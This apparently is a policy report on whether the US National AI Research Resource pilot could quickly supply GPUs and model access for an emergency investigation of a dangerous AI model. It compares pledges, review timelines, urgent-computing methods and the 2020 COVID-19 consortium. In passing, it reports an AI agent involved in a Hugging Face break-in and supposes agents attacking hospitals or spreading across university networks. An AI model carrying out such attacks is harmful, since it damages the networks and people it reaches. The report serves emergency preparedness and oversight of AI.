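| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Credits for at least 20 research projects | Paused |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impact, and up to $250,000 for minority-serving institutions | Open |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers on climate-related projects | Open |

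Google Cloud was also paused, although Google had originally pledged mostly notebook software, datasets and help with competitions and model testing. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) already listed the same three clouds as paused in September 2025. Neither set of slides gives a reason. The companies may have given everything they promised for a two-year pilot, or NAIRR may have had too few suitable requests.

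NVIDIA delivered a good deal of computing before the pause. In June 2026 it said it had given researchers sole use of at least four DGX machines for at least a month. A DGX machine normally has eight GPUs, so the minimum was 32 GPUs, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model. A University of Michigan group received 40 GPUs and used them to train models of molecules for energy storage. NVIDIA's account doesn't include a total for the computing researchers had used. AIwire's *NSF Awards SDSC a Grant for NAIRR Pilot Research* (2024) reports that NSF paid the San Diego centre to support the groups using the donated machines.

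Microsoft offers linked clusters of A100s to selected projects, and prefers projects that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. For smaller jobs it recommends single machines with at most four A100s or two H100s. The four-A100 machine has 320 GB of GPU memory, less than half of what GLM-5.2 needs at one byte per parameter, so emergency analysts would have to qualify for a cluster to run it.

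OpenAI's $1 million is the pledge closest to emergency work, but it is small for that purpose. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI credit in six days last summer, and at that rate the pledge would last about two weeks. It would go further on routine projects. Michael and Middelkoop's slides include a sample application for $16,000 of OpenAI credit to serve a public data site for a year, and the pledge would cover about 60 projects of that size.

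Some contributions are newer. Voltage Park, a cloud company, joined after the launch, and NSF said the company's gift would support projects in science, engineering, health and climate. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, brought in IBM, Red Hat and the Mass Open Cloud through NAIRR's Deep Partnerships scheme, in which companies work closely with a few research teams and set their own deadlines and expectations. NSF's page still lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise's offer of supercomputer time as a "proposed contribution".

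NAIRR can also get around the pauses by giving researchers money to spend on cloud services. ACCESS's *CloudBank* describes awards in dollars that researchers can spend at Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The award holder becomes an ordinary customer and doesn't have to rely on a company's generosity, but the money doesn't free machines that other customers have already booked.

### Why a credit is not standby capacity

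Standby capacity is computing that a team can use at short notice, because the owner either keeps it free or can push other work aside. Cloud credits look like standby capacity when expressed as GPU-hours, because dividing Voltage Park's one million GPU-hours by the length of an emergency in hours gives the number of GPUs that could run throughout.

| Time over which a team spends one million GPU-hours | GPUs running continuously |
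|---|---|
| One year | About 114 |
| 30 days | About 1,390 |
| 7 days | About 5,950 |
| 72 hours | About 13,900 |

The calculation shows how much computing the gift would pay for, but not how many GPUs Voltage Park has free at a given time. If the company has rented out every machine, a researcher with a million hours of credit has to wait like any other customer. In late 2025, NVIDIA's finance chief was already describing the clouds as sold out.

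An emergency team has no promise that 480 GPUs will be available within a day of asking. The gift itself is large enough, since running 480 GPUs takes 11,520 GPU-hours a day and a million GPU-hours would cover 86 days. A provider could make the promise by keeping 480 GPUs idle, but that would use up 4.2 million GPU-hours a year, more than four times the gift, and cost about $12.6 million at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. An agreement to interrupt other customers would be cheaper, though the provider would have to compensate them or sell them a discounted service in advance.

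Donors also generally want their credits spent. Microsoft prefers teams that start at once and keep the machines busy, which makes sense for getting research done but works against holding capacity in reserve. By the time an emergency came, researchers might have used most of a donor's credits, and the rest might be committed to named projects with up to 12 months to finish.

NVIDIA's arrangement gave each team dedicated hardware for a month or more, so a team that already had its machine could have switched to a new problem the same day. This would have worked only if the team happened to have the right skills and NVIDIA agreed to the change of subject.

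### Who controls each part

NSF has most influence over the university machines because it pays for nearly all of them, but university staff run them. The NAIRR Operations Center coordinates the providers and builds the common portal, as Bruch describes. After reviewers approve a project, a committee with a representative from every provider matches it to a machine. Operations Center staff who wanted 480 GPUs tomorrow would probably have to ask colleagues at other institutions.

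The two centres that would receive an urgent request manage more than half of the suitable GPUs themselves. San Diego and Texas lead the Operations Center and also run Expanse and Vista, which together have 744 of the 1,360 H100s. Texas has Horizon as well. DeltaAI, the other large group, accepts advance reservations, according to ACCESS's *NCSA DeltaAI*. Whether the centres may drop other people's work for an emergency depends on their awards and on queue rules.

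The Energy Department owns its machines and decides what happens to them. It extended Summit's operation when scientists wanted more time on it, then shut it down a year later. NAIRR lost seven-eighths of its computing while demand for its resources was growing. The shutdown was not improper, since Summit was old and the department had offered time on it without promising a replacement. In an emergency, however, the department might want its computers for its own response, and NAIRR could not expect priority.

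Company gifts rest on the weakest commitments. Antypas (2024), who then ran the NSF office in charge of the pilot, says in *Broadening Access to AI Resources* that the contributing companies signed "MOIs" with NSF, presumably memoranda of intent. Such a memorandum normally records what each side plans to do and is seldom enforceable. Her chart of the pilot's governance puts federal agencies on the steering committee and companies in a separate forum, where they advise on the use of resources. Companies therefore did not direct the pilot, but they could limit what they gave. Anthropic restricted its gift by number and subject, and Groq, which makes chips for running models quickly, limited its own to ten research teams. A contribution can also stop while the programme carries on, as the three paused clouds show.

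### When the failing model belongs to a contributor

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all contribute to NAIRR and develop AI models. If one of their models caused the emergency, the company would be supplying tools to people investigating its own product. Its lawyers might advise it to share as little as possible, and its engineers might want to find the cause before outsiders do. The company could delay access, or offer plenty of computing but little information.

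Company representatives sit on the matching committee, so Google could see a researcher's proposal to study a fault in a Google model. According to Dahan and colleagues, applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can request that companies not see their proposals. An emergency team short of hardware might well need company GPUs, and then it would not have that choice.

The companies' interests also overlap. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to NAIRR researchers through Azure, so it has a commercial reason to care about a fault in them. NVIDIA sells GPUs to most of the large developers. Neither would necessarily obstruct an inquiry, but a government that wanted a supplier with no stake in the result would have few choices, and the university machines would be the best of them. Voltage Park rents out hardware, so its interests are simpler than those of a company defending its own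 model.

University researchers have conflicts of interest too. Gil and Jha's workshop found that AI researchers rely on companies' goodwill for some key resources, especially cloud computing, software services and open models. A professor whose students need cloud credits from a company next year might soften a finding critical of it, even without being asked. The professor may also have worked for the company or hope to. Members of an emergency team would need to declare such links at the start, as expert panels in medicine usually do.

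### API access and weights

Control of the models matters as much as control of the computers. Antypas listed "API access to closed models" among the resources contributed to the pilot, and Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the field, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the providers. A provider can record a researcher's questions, block some of them, limit their number and switch the model off.

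Gil and Jha list ten kinds of AI research that need large shared resources. One is probing a model with questions, which requires only an API. Another is analysing a trained model, which normally requires its weights. An emergency team could use an API to show that a model helps with a cyberattack and to test whether a new safeguard stops the model from helping. The team could not use an API to search for the internal cause, or to check that a repair had removed the fault rather than hidden it.

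The API also stops being useful if the company switches the model off. In July, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept testing it, though switching it off may have been the safest course.

NAIRR's own collection is strongest in the models that companies control least. Meta supports research on its downloadable Llama models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, shares its models along with their training data and training software, so a team can investigate whether a fault came from something in the data. The weights alone seldom reveal this. Microsoft's catalogue offers more than a thousand models, including open ones. Groq lets researchers bring their own models, according to Lockwood.

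Open-weight models are also useful when the failing model is closed. An open model on a university machine could read the logs or grade test answers while the developer ran the closed model on its own computers. METR's investigators had to use an OpenAI model to read evidence about OpenAI's models, and this arrangement would avoid that. Outside investigators would still depend on the developer to provide truthful logs and run the right version of the model.

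### Company cooperation in a crisis

Companies may well cooperate in an emergency. In July OpenAI let critics into its offices, gave them free use of a model and raised their usage limit tenfold. Companies also contributed computing time to COVID-19 research in 2020. A developer with a dangerous fault usually wants to fix it quickly, and has customers and regulators to satisfy. Its competitors have reason to help too, since a frightening failure by one company can bring restrictions on all of them. On this view, the memoranda and pauses are a poor guide to how companies would behave in an emergency, because they are part of the routine management of a research programme.

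The argument is persuasive for spare computing. A large cloud company can find a few hundred GPUs if its executives decide to, and lending them to an inquiry into someone else's model costs it little. The argument is less persuasive for information about the company's own model. OpenAI was cooperative and had already admitted the incident, yet it handed over the fuller set of transcripts only after the outsiders had pointed out gaps. A company that disputed the fault, or faced large legal claims, would probably give less.

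Even willing companies take time to agree terms. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the investigators first worked in OpenAI's offices 13 days later, on 29 July. That is quick for a negotiation between a company and its critics, but an emergency team might have only two or three days. A provider could sign an agreement in advance that specified how many GPUs it would supply, how quickly, and which models outsiders could examine. NAIRR's published pledges state amounts of credit and numbers of projects, but none sets a deadline for supplying computing.

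## How an application becomes running computer time

A research team that applies to NAIRR can wait up to three months for a decision, then another one to three weeks for access to a machine. The shortest stated review time is two weeks, and none of the application routes is meant for emergencies. Supercomputer centres can start an urgent job within hours, but only if the team already has accounts and the centre has already agreed to put other work aside.

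These pilot rules could change as the new Operations Center moves the pilot's functions into the permanent service, a task described in MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

### Who can apply

A federal agency can apply to NAIRR without an academic partner. NSF's call for proposals, which the grant-listing site Granted AI reproduces, is also open to universities, non-profit organisations, federally funded research centres, and state, local and tribal agencies. Start-ups and small businesses can apply if they have federal grants. CAISI could therefore apply, as could a state government or a non-profit hospital whose network an AI agent had attacked. A large company in the same position probably could not, although Dahan and colleagues note that some commercial organisations may qualify.

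Everyone on the project has to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Only a few systems require US citizenship. Individual providers can set stricter rules than NAIRR's, so an eligible agency might still be unable to use a particular machine.

NAIRR's openness rule would be a larger problem for CAISI. Teams must produce publishable results and make them public as far as possible, and NAIRR posts each project's title, summary and leader's name on its website. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Unless NAIRR made an exception, CAISI could be eligible to apply but unable to accept the conditions. A university team could accept them more easily, though publishing a fault before anyone had fixed it might help attackers.

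### The routes and their stated times

The table lists the terms that Dahan and colleagues set out in January 2026. It also includes the sandbox route, which comes from a later copy of the portal's home page on Granted AI.

| Route | What the applicant sends | Stated time to a decision | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Proposal of up to three pages | Up to three months | 12 months of use |
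| Start-up | Online form, with one optional page | Two weeks | One system for up to three months, with a cap on the amount |
| Classroom | Course description of up to three pages | Similar to research | Courses and short training, with all learners in the United States |
| Deep Partnerships | Proposal similar to research | Varies by company | Varies by company |
| Sandbox | Not stated | Not stated | An isolated environment for experiments |

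Decisions on research requests have become slower. In May 2024, requests that arrived by the 15th of the month were due a decision by the end of that month, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). Under the current call, decisions are due by the end of the following month. A team that applies on 15 January should hear by 28 February, 44 days later. A team that applies on 16 January falls into the next cycle and could wait 74 days, until 31 March. The 15th is a soft deadline, so staff may accept a late request.

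NAIRR depends on volunteers to review proposals and asks for more of them on its home page. Volunteers with other jobs are reasonable for a monthly cycle, but nobody can expect them to answer at night or over a weekend. A single computing centre can decide faster. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Call for Proposals* for its Neocortex system closed on 7 June 2026 and promised answers by 15 June.

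The start-up route is the obvious choice for a team in a hurry, but it is meant for trying out a machine and measuring how much time a full project would need, so the cap could be too low for a large set of tests. A team that already has a NAIRR project can also ask for a supplement, which goes through a process similar to the original application, or for an "Expansion" award. Michael and Middelkoop describe an accelerated review for Expansion awards but don't say how long it takes.

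The other routes would be more useful before an emergency than during one. The classroom route accepts short training courses, so an instructor could use it to teach future responders how to run and test a large model. A team could also practise in a sandbox, which is separate from the main system. Researchers can get some models, datasets and software through NAIRR without a proposal, which would save an emergency team one step even if it used them elsewhere.

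### What reviewers look for

Reviewers judge research proposals on six points: how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team can start soon, whether the method is feasible, why the team needs NAIRR, what experience the team has, and whether its estimate of the computing it needs is sound. An emergency project could do well on the first few, since improving the security and interpretability of AI is a focus area and the team would be ready to start.

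The estimate would be harder to write. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to show every step of the arithmetic, and they criticise a sample request whose figures don't add up. One of the samples they praise asks for 50,000 GPU-hours. It multiplies the 500 GPU-hours that an earlier run took by the number of runs planned for each task. A team facing an unfamiliar model has no earlier run to base its estimate on and can't know how many tests it will need.

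The emergency team would not need an unusual amount of computing. Using 480 GPUs for a day takes 11,520 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of that sample request. But the team would need NAIRR's reviewers to decide how much it could use the next day, and an ordinary allocation only sets how much a project may use over several months.

Two other rules make NAIRR harder to use in an emergency. NAIRR gives extra scientific review to work that no funding body has already reviewed, which would include a project devised the same day as the request. It can also cut the allocation of a team that doesn't use its time promptly, so an agency that obtained an allocation now and saved it for a crisis would risk losing it.

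### Accounts and the employer's permission

After a proposal passes review, the matching committee assigns it to a provider and can change the machine or the amount. The provider then takes one to three weeks to set the team up.

Setting up accounts is awkward when users come from several organisations. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026), a review of time-critical work on supercomputers, describes two usual arrangements. Either every outsider applies for an account, which gives the centre's staff more people to manage, or the whole group shares one account, which makes it hard to trace who did what. A shared account could spoil the evidence in an investigation of a possible crime or a security breach.

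A team with an existing project could avoid some of this process. ACCESS lets a project's manager request extra users. If NAIRR allows the same, a professor with an active project could add agency staff within days. The provider would probably still have to agree to the change in research topic.

Researchers' employers may also want to approve their use of an AI resource. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens between the award of a resource and a university's permission to use it, based on the public documents of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR, as they stood on 19 September. AI models helped to code the documents in two separate passes.

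Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet, but both passes found just three across the ten programmes. The documents for eight programmes in one pass, and nine in the other, did not clearly show how a researcher could get from the award to the intended use without further action by the institution. Both passes marked NAIRR's path as unclear.

The NAIRR result deserves little weight. The length of an award is coded as "not stated", although the call gives 12 months. For NAIRR, Lavinda cites an NSF overview page rather than the call. The two passes also matched on the path to use for only five of the ten programmes.

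Lavinda then traced one of her own requests. A company had awarded her a workspace for 25 users, and her university told staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether she and her supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and what approval they needed. The system issued a ticket automatically, but eighteen days later she had received no substantive answer, and she still had none when she published the study.

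This is a single case, reported by the person who was waiting, and it did not involve a NAIRR award. The university may have been considering the request, and other universities may answer in a day. Those that have used national supercomputers for decades may not require this approval. In a national emergency, a university president could also decide by telephone, if the researcher knew whom to ask. Lavinda recommends that universities publish who makes these decisions and how long an answer should take. She also suggests that programmes report the time from award to first use, which would be more useful to emergency planners than a count of projects.

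### From the first login to a running job

A team with working accounts still has to copy its software, the model and any logs to the machine. Many teams pack their programs into a container, a single file that includes all the supporting software and runs in much the same way on different computers. A container built in advance can save days of fixing incompatible software.

Copying the 1,000 GB of the trillion-parameter example takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Reuther and colleagues warn that storage on shared machines can run up to 100 times slower than expected when other users overload it. In that worst case, the same copy would take 22 hours. On some supercomputers, the processors have no direct internet connection, so the team has to copy everything to the centre's storage first.

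The job then goes into a queue. Centres have traditionally kept their machines as full as possible, often above 95 per cent, because this helps justify the price to whoever paid for them. At 95 per cent, a machine of Vista's size would have about 30 GPUs free, enough for one copy of such a model but far fewer than 480. Waits range from minutes to weeks and are hard to predict, because users give the scheduling software the longest time their job could run, and many jobs finish early.

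### How urgent jobs get ahead

Urgent computing means running time-critical jobs on shared supercomputers ahead of the normal queue. Reuther and colleagues describe several ways to do it. They have spent a decade organising workshops on the subject and want more centres to adopt it, so their account is favourable, but they acknowledge that much remains unsettled.

A reservation sets aside part of a machine for a stated period, which works well for a planned experiment or drill. An emergency comes without notice, so a centre would have to keep nodes reserved all the time or wait for running jobs to finish.

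Some centres keep a few nodes free. Reuther and colleagues report a common view that less than 10 per cent of a machine is enough for most people who need an immediate start, though specialists still disagree about what to do when it isn't enough. Ten per cent of NAIRR's 1,360 H100s would be 136 GPUs spread over five centres. These could run several copies of a large model, and a team could begin asking it questions within minutes. The full set of tests would need more than three times as many GPUs.

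Priority moves a job to the front of the queue but does not stop jobs that are already running. Vista has 608 GPUs. If all of them were running 48-hour jobs that had started at evenly spaced times, about 13 GPUs would become free each hour. A team with priority would have 16 GPUs after about 75 minutes but would wait 38 hours for 480.

The quickest method is preemption, in which the centre stops running jobs to make room. How much work the interrupted users lose depends on whether their programs save their progress. A training program can regularly write a checkpoint to disk, containing the model's current weights and the other numbers it needs to resume. If every program saves once an hour, stopping jobs on 480 GPUs wastes about 240 GPU-hours. If none saves and the average job is halfway through its 48 hours, stopping them wastes 11,520 GPU-hours, as much as the emergency team would use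 in a day.

Some centres encourage users to accept interruption by offering a lower price or an earlier start for interruptible jobs. The idea is not yet routine. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, allows such jobs but finds that few people use them, and it is looking for better incentives. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, by contrast, people who need an immediate start have priority on most of the machines, and the staff try to launch their jobs within a few seconds.

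Prepared teams can move their work to another computing centre quickly. Scientists using the X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California take rapid measurements of tiny crystals, and they need the analysis while the experiment is still running so that they can adjust it. They send the data to NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre in Berkeley. In 2025 a power failure shut down most of NERSC's supercomputers during an experiment. The team copied its data and records to Oak Ridge in Tennessee within about 30 minutes and was analysing new measurements there about an hour after the failure.

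The software was in containers and could run on several kinds of machine, and the database that tracked the work was still running at NERSC. The team must have already had access to Oak Ridge, since nobody could have completed a new application in that time. Several of the review's authors work at the Berkeley laboratory that runs NERSC, so they had reason to choose a successful example. Even so, the case shows that a large analysis can be moved across the country in an hour once the permissions and software are ready.

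GWDG also runs a service that would suit a victim who needs to read logs. It keeps a changing number of AI models running on its supercomputer alongside ordinary research jobs, and people use them through a web page without applying for nodes or waiting in a queue. The service can handle about 200 requests a second and doesn't store users' questions on the server. Hugging Face set up its own model in July, and a similar service on an American university machine could spare a hospital that work.

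### A 72-hour request

Suppose a foreign company releases a powerful open-weight model on a Monday morning. CAISI wants to know by Thursday morning whether the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and it needs 480 GPUs for 24 hours, or 11,520 GPU-hours. The table compares a start-up request with a request under urgent rules, which NAIRR doesn't have. It assumes that the start-up cap would allow that many GPU-hours and that no other agency had already reserved the machine.

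| Step | Start-up request, current rules | Assumed urgent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Write the request | 4 hours (assumed) | 1 hour, by telephone and a short form |
| Review | 14 days (stated) | 2 hours, by an official on call |
| Accounts and access | 7 to 21 days (stated for research awards) | None, because the team already has accounts |
| Employer's permission | None (assumed) | None, because the employer agreed in advance |
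| Copy the model and set up software | 1 day (assumed) | 6 hours, with a container already tested |
| Wait for 480 GPUs | 2 days (assumed) | 1 hour, to save and stop other jobs |
| Run the tests | 1 day | 1 day |
| Read and check the results | 1 day (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
| **Total** | **About 26 to 40 days** | **58 hours** |

Under the current rules, CAISI would get its answer in the fourth week at the earliest if every step took the time shown. Staff would probably work faster in a real emergency, but they would be inventing the procedure as they went. The consortium that lent computers for COVID-19 research in 2020 took nine days to start, while CAISI would have three days for the whole job.

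The urgent rules leave 14 hours to spare, which one failed run could use up. Without preemption, the request would be late even if the team started testing on the first GPUs to come free and added more each hour. Under the earlier queue assumptions, the team would finish the tests 43 hours after joining the queue and have its answer after 76 hours in all. Setting up the software while waiting could save a few hours but would still leave almost no time for mistakes.

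A smaller request, for 16 GPUs, would be ready in little more than an hour with priority alone, and CAISI could have early findings on Tuesday. A sensible plan would be to request those GPUs at once and stop other people's jobs only if the early findings were worrying.

### Delays that more hardware would not remove

More GPUs would shorten only the queue and the tests, which take three days out of at least 26 in the start-up column. Even with unlimited computers, CAISI would wait more than three weeks. Most of the wait is for review and account set-up. NAIRR could reduce it by approving a few teams and opening their accounts in advance, then repeating the security checks each year. This would require some staff time but no new machine.

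People outside NAIRR can also cause delays. A university's lawyers may need to approve the use of a victim's logs, and a company may take days to release a private model, or may refuse. Secret material would require separate security approval. Someone would also need the authority to put other researchers' work aside, and a centre's director might not want to do this based only on a phone call.

The last day in the table is for people to read and check the test results. AI models can help with the reading, and more GPUs would let a team run a second model to check the first. Someone who understands cyberattacks would still have to decide which model was right, and a faster machine might produce more results for that person to read.

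## How research computers were redirected in 2020 and the reserve planned afterwards

In March 2020, companies, federal agencies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to pool their supercomputers for research on the disease. Its first project started nine days after IBM took the idea to the White House. The consortium is the closest precedent for using NAIRR in an AI emergency. Federal planners drew on it in 2021 to design a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, but in March 2025 specialists were still asking the government to create one. NAIRR already has several of the reserve's planned parts, including shared computers and a central office. But it has no published rules for switching to emergency work, and no spare capacity to make up for the research that such work would delay.

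### Nine days in March 2020

At the start of March 2020, organisations were responding to the coronavirus separately. NSF on 5 March invited coronavirus researchers to use its supercomputers, Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits, and the Energy Department was arranging for virus researchers to use its laboratories. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* how these efforts came together. They all helped run the consortium, but they are frank about its failings.

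| March 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–12 | IBM and other supercomputing specialists start discussing how to help |
| 14–15 | Michael Rosenfield of IBM puts the idea to the Energy Department's laboratories, which support it |
| 17 | Darío Gil, the head of IBM Research, takes it to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, at the White House |
| 19 | The White House and NSF ask John Towns of the University of Illinois to help handle applications |
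| 22 | The application system is ready, and President Trump announces the consortium |
| 23 | The website opens |
| 24 | The first proposal arrives |
| 26 | The first project starts |

The work took about 15 days from the first discussions, including most of a week that IBM and the national laboratories spent on the idea before the White House heard of it. The consortium had received 50 proposals from researchers by 15 April and 100 by 9 May.

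Two days passed between the first proposal and the first project. At that speed, CAISI's imagined request for 480 GPUs would take just over a week: four hours to write, two days for review and access, a day to set up the software, two days in the queue, and two days to run the tests and read the results. This is much faster than NAIRR's start-up route, which would take 26 days or more, but it would still miss a 72-hour deadline by four days. The estimate also assumes the consortium already exists when the emergency begins.

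### Starting without contracts

The members accepted a short statement of intent to give COVID-19 researchers free computing and expertise, and had no formal legal agreements with one another. Each member took part at its own risk and without liability to the others, and none was to influence or restrict another. Lawyers for a dozen organisations could easily have spent months on a contract covering the same points.

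NSF supplied the application system. Manish Parashar, who ran NSF's office for advanced computing, suggested using the software from XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS later replaced. The software was already handling nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year, and Towns's team adapted it in three days.

Two committees then divided the decisions. Scientists on the review committee judged each proposal's likely benefit, its technical approach, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and its estimate of the computing required. Representatives of the computing providers on the matching committee found a machine for each approved project. Applicants could request a system they already knew how to use. Because the decisions were divided this way, neither committee needed the other's knowledge.

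Each team still had to open accounts through its host's normal procedure, the only step at which anyone signed an agreement. The organisers expected long delays at this step, but staff at the computing centres put these requests first, and it typically took a day or two.

NAIRR's procedure is very similar. It has its own matching committee, and its six criteria include four of the consortium's five in some form. But NAIRR allows providers one to three weeks to give a team access. The consortium's speed seems to have come mostly from the attention people gave each request, backed by the president's announcement. NAIRR's providers could probably give a handful of urgent requests the same attention if they agreed to, though they might not keep it up for months.

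### What the consortium supplied and achieved

The consortium opened with over 300 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Within several months it had 43 members in the United States and abroad, with a combined capacity of over 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs. Nine affiliated organisations contributed expertise and support.

The consortium's figure of 50,000 GPUs counts whole machines, although members offered only some access and kept running other work on them. Comparing it with NAIRR's 1,360 H100s therefore exaggerates the difference. The consortium had no common accounting system, so its organisers had no overall record of how much computing the projects used.

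The Energy Department's Summit supercomputer alone had about 27,500 GPUs, roughly half of the consortium's total. Summit is no longer part of NAIRR, so an AI version of the consortium would need to bring in the department's large machines separately.

By November 2021 the consortium had supported over 115 projects, and it had reviewed more than 200 proposals. Brase and colleagues count over 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of that year. They give several examples of practical work:

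- A University of Tennessee team used Summit and Google's cloud to look for drugs that might act against the virus. Laboratory tests of its predictions identified three approved drug compounds that made live virus less infectious. Two of the compounds that the team identified had entered clinical trials.
- A Duke University team used Microsoft's cloud to simulate the air flow when patients with different lungs share one ventilator. The work allowed the team to apply to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation.
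- A team at the University of California San Diego forecast the need for hospital and intensive-care beds in each county. The state's public health department carried the model on its website.

These examples don't show how much the consortium changed the course of the pandemic. Some teams might have found computers elsewhere, and a promising compound in a trial is not yet a treatment. The organisers call the direct, near-term effect "mixed". The projects closest to patients had the best chance of helping quickly, but they did less well than the basic science projects. Medical groups had less experience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data hindered their work, and the consortium had few links with the hospitals and agencies handling the outbreak.

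### Openness and late contact with other agencies

The consortium had no contracts, so it had no agreed terms for confidential work. For that reason, and because it mixed public and private machines, it supported only open, publishable research. A drug company that wanted to keep its results private could not take part.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan based on the consortium's experience, calls the rule about publishing results "inadequate" for many of the most important uses of an emergency reserve, such as cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, and homeland security. Much of the work in an AI emergency would fall into these areas, and NAIRR has a similar rule.

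The consortium also brought in the emergency agencies too late. Working earlier with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could have increased the consortium's effect on patient care and on the study of how the disease spread. Those agencies had data and knew which questions officials needed answered. In an AI emergency, CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would probably have that knowledge. NAIRR's computing centres would need to know beforehand whom to call at both agencies and what each could share.

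### The research that had to wait

The National Science and Technology Council says that moving the computers to pandemic work put advances in other fields on hold and could have harmed the country's long-term competitiveness. It also says the change significantly affected the workloads of the people involved, who were improvising the procedures. It does not quantify these effects.

The amount of NAIRR research lost would depend mostly on how long the emergency lasted. NAIRR's 1,360 H100s could supply about 11.9 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously.

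| Emergency use of 480 GPUs | GPU-hours taken | Share of the H100s' yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 11,520 | 0.1 per cent |
| One week | 80,640 | 0.7 per cent |
| 30 days | 345,600 | 2.9 per cent |
| One year | 4.2 million | 35 per cent |

A one-day test would take very little computing time from other researchers in total, even counting the work some would lose when their jobs stopped. The consortium ran for more than 18 months, and an arrangement that long would remove a third of the H100s from normal use.

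The loss would also fall unevenly. A doctoral student might miss a deadline because her job was on Vista rather than another machine. ACCESS users who share these machines would lose computing time to emergency work for a programme they had never joined. A centre could reduce the harm by extending everyone's allocation afterwards, but that would not help someone who had already missed a deadline.

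### The 2021 plan for a standing reserve

The consortium's organisers wanted the next response to start with agreements and staff already in place. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public suggestions in December 2020 and received seven replies, at least four of them from the consortium's leaders or members. Parashar and Barbara Helland of the Energy Department, who had both helped run the consortium, were on the plan's writing team. The plan therefore contains detailed practical knowledge but little outside criticism of the idea.

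The reserve would resemble the US Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which keep civilian ships and aircraft available to the military in a crisis. Computing providers would continue their ordinary work until the government activated the reserve, then provide an agreed share of their machines and staff.

A programme office would write criteria in advance for activating and deactivating the reserve, with matching scenarios. It would negotiate agreements with providers and federal agencies, run a standing system for proposals, and hold at least one exercise a year. If a crisis met the criteria, the office would begin the approval process. If the crisis was unforeseen, it could still work with experts and responders to request activation. A separate federal body would approve activation and the rules for sharing out the computers, and an advisory board would review how well the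 reserve worked.

An AI emergency might have to use the procedure for unforeseen events, because the plan's examples are mostly natural disasters, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble, though it also mentions cybersecurity. The plan says the reserve should mobilise quickly but sets no deadline in hours or days. It also asks users for a plan to release their data and code to the public, which is hard to reconcile with its own advice to move beyond open research.

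The National Science and Technology Council estimates running costs of $2 million a year for the programme office and another $2 million for a software platform that would join the providers' machines and assign them on demand. The larger expense is the extra computing capacity, which according to the plan must be 20 per cent above normal, at a yearly cost equal to 20 per cent of an agency's spending on these resources.

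Researchers would use the extra machines in ordinary times. Suppose a centre with 600 GPUs receives money for 120 more, and its researchers normally use all 720. In an emergency, the centre gives up 480 GPUs for a week, or 80,640 GPU-hours. The additional 120 GPUs supply that amount in 28 days, so over a year the researchers still gain much more computing time than they lose. This answers much of the objection about displaced research, provided that someone pays for the machines.

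The NAIRR Task Force proposed spending $2.25 billion on resources over six years, or $375 million a year. Adding 20 per cent to a system of that size would cost $75 million a year, nearly 19 times the combined cost of the office and platform. At NAIRR's present size, adding 20 per cent would mean about 272 H100s.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a consortium member that builds supercomputers, said in its reply to the White House that providers should not be free to opt out once their machines matched an identified need. It also warned that a crisis might put the reserve's own computers out of action. Unlike a biological virus, an AI agent might spread through university networks and disable the supercomputers, or a centre might disconnect its machines as a precaution. The reserve would therefore need providers on separate networks, and some way for their staff to communicate if the usual portal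 failed.

### A gas leak and a volcano

Federal planners tested the idea in August 2024 with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, ran it. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, say that it brought together 20 experts from 14 organisations, including NSF, NASA, FEMA and the Defense and Energy Departments. Two universities, Utah and California San Diego, took part, but no companies did. Only six people completed the questionnaire the organisers sent beforehand.

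The morning scenario was a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay. The afternoon scenario was an eruption of Mount Rainier, and participants considered what they would need one week and six months later. They listed computers, data and experts that could help, the people who might use them, ways to choose between requests, and the legal powers agencies would need.

Participants worried most about legal authority. They thought agencies could solve technical problems fairly quickly if enough people worked on them, but that getting permission to join the reserve or share resources might take months, even in a crisis, and might require action by Congress or the president. According to notes from the exercise, NASA would need emergency authority to admit people who were not already in its systems, and only Defense Department users with security clearances can run work on the department's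 supercomputers.

The participants also disagreed, or were unsure, about the reserve's purpose. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, far too many for the reserve to help with them all, but if it responded only to emergencies as large as COVID-19, it would almost never be used. They also distinguished research on a disaster from help with immediate decisions, such as where to evacuate people. The reserve's plans focused on research. CAISI's question about a dangerous model would be more like the evacuation decision, because an official would be waiting for the answer before acting.

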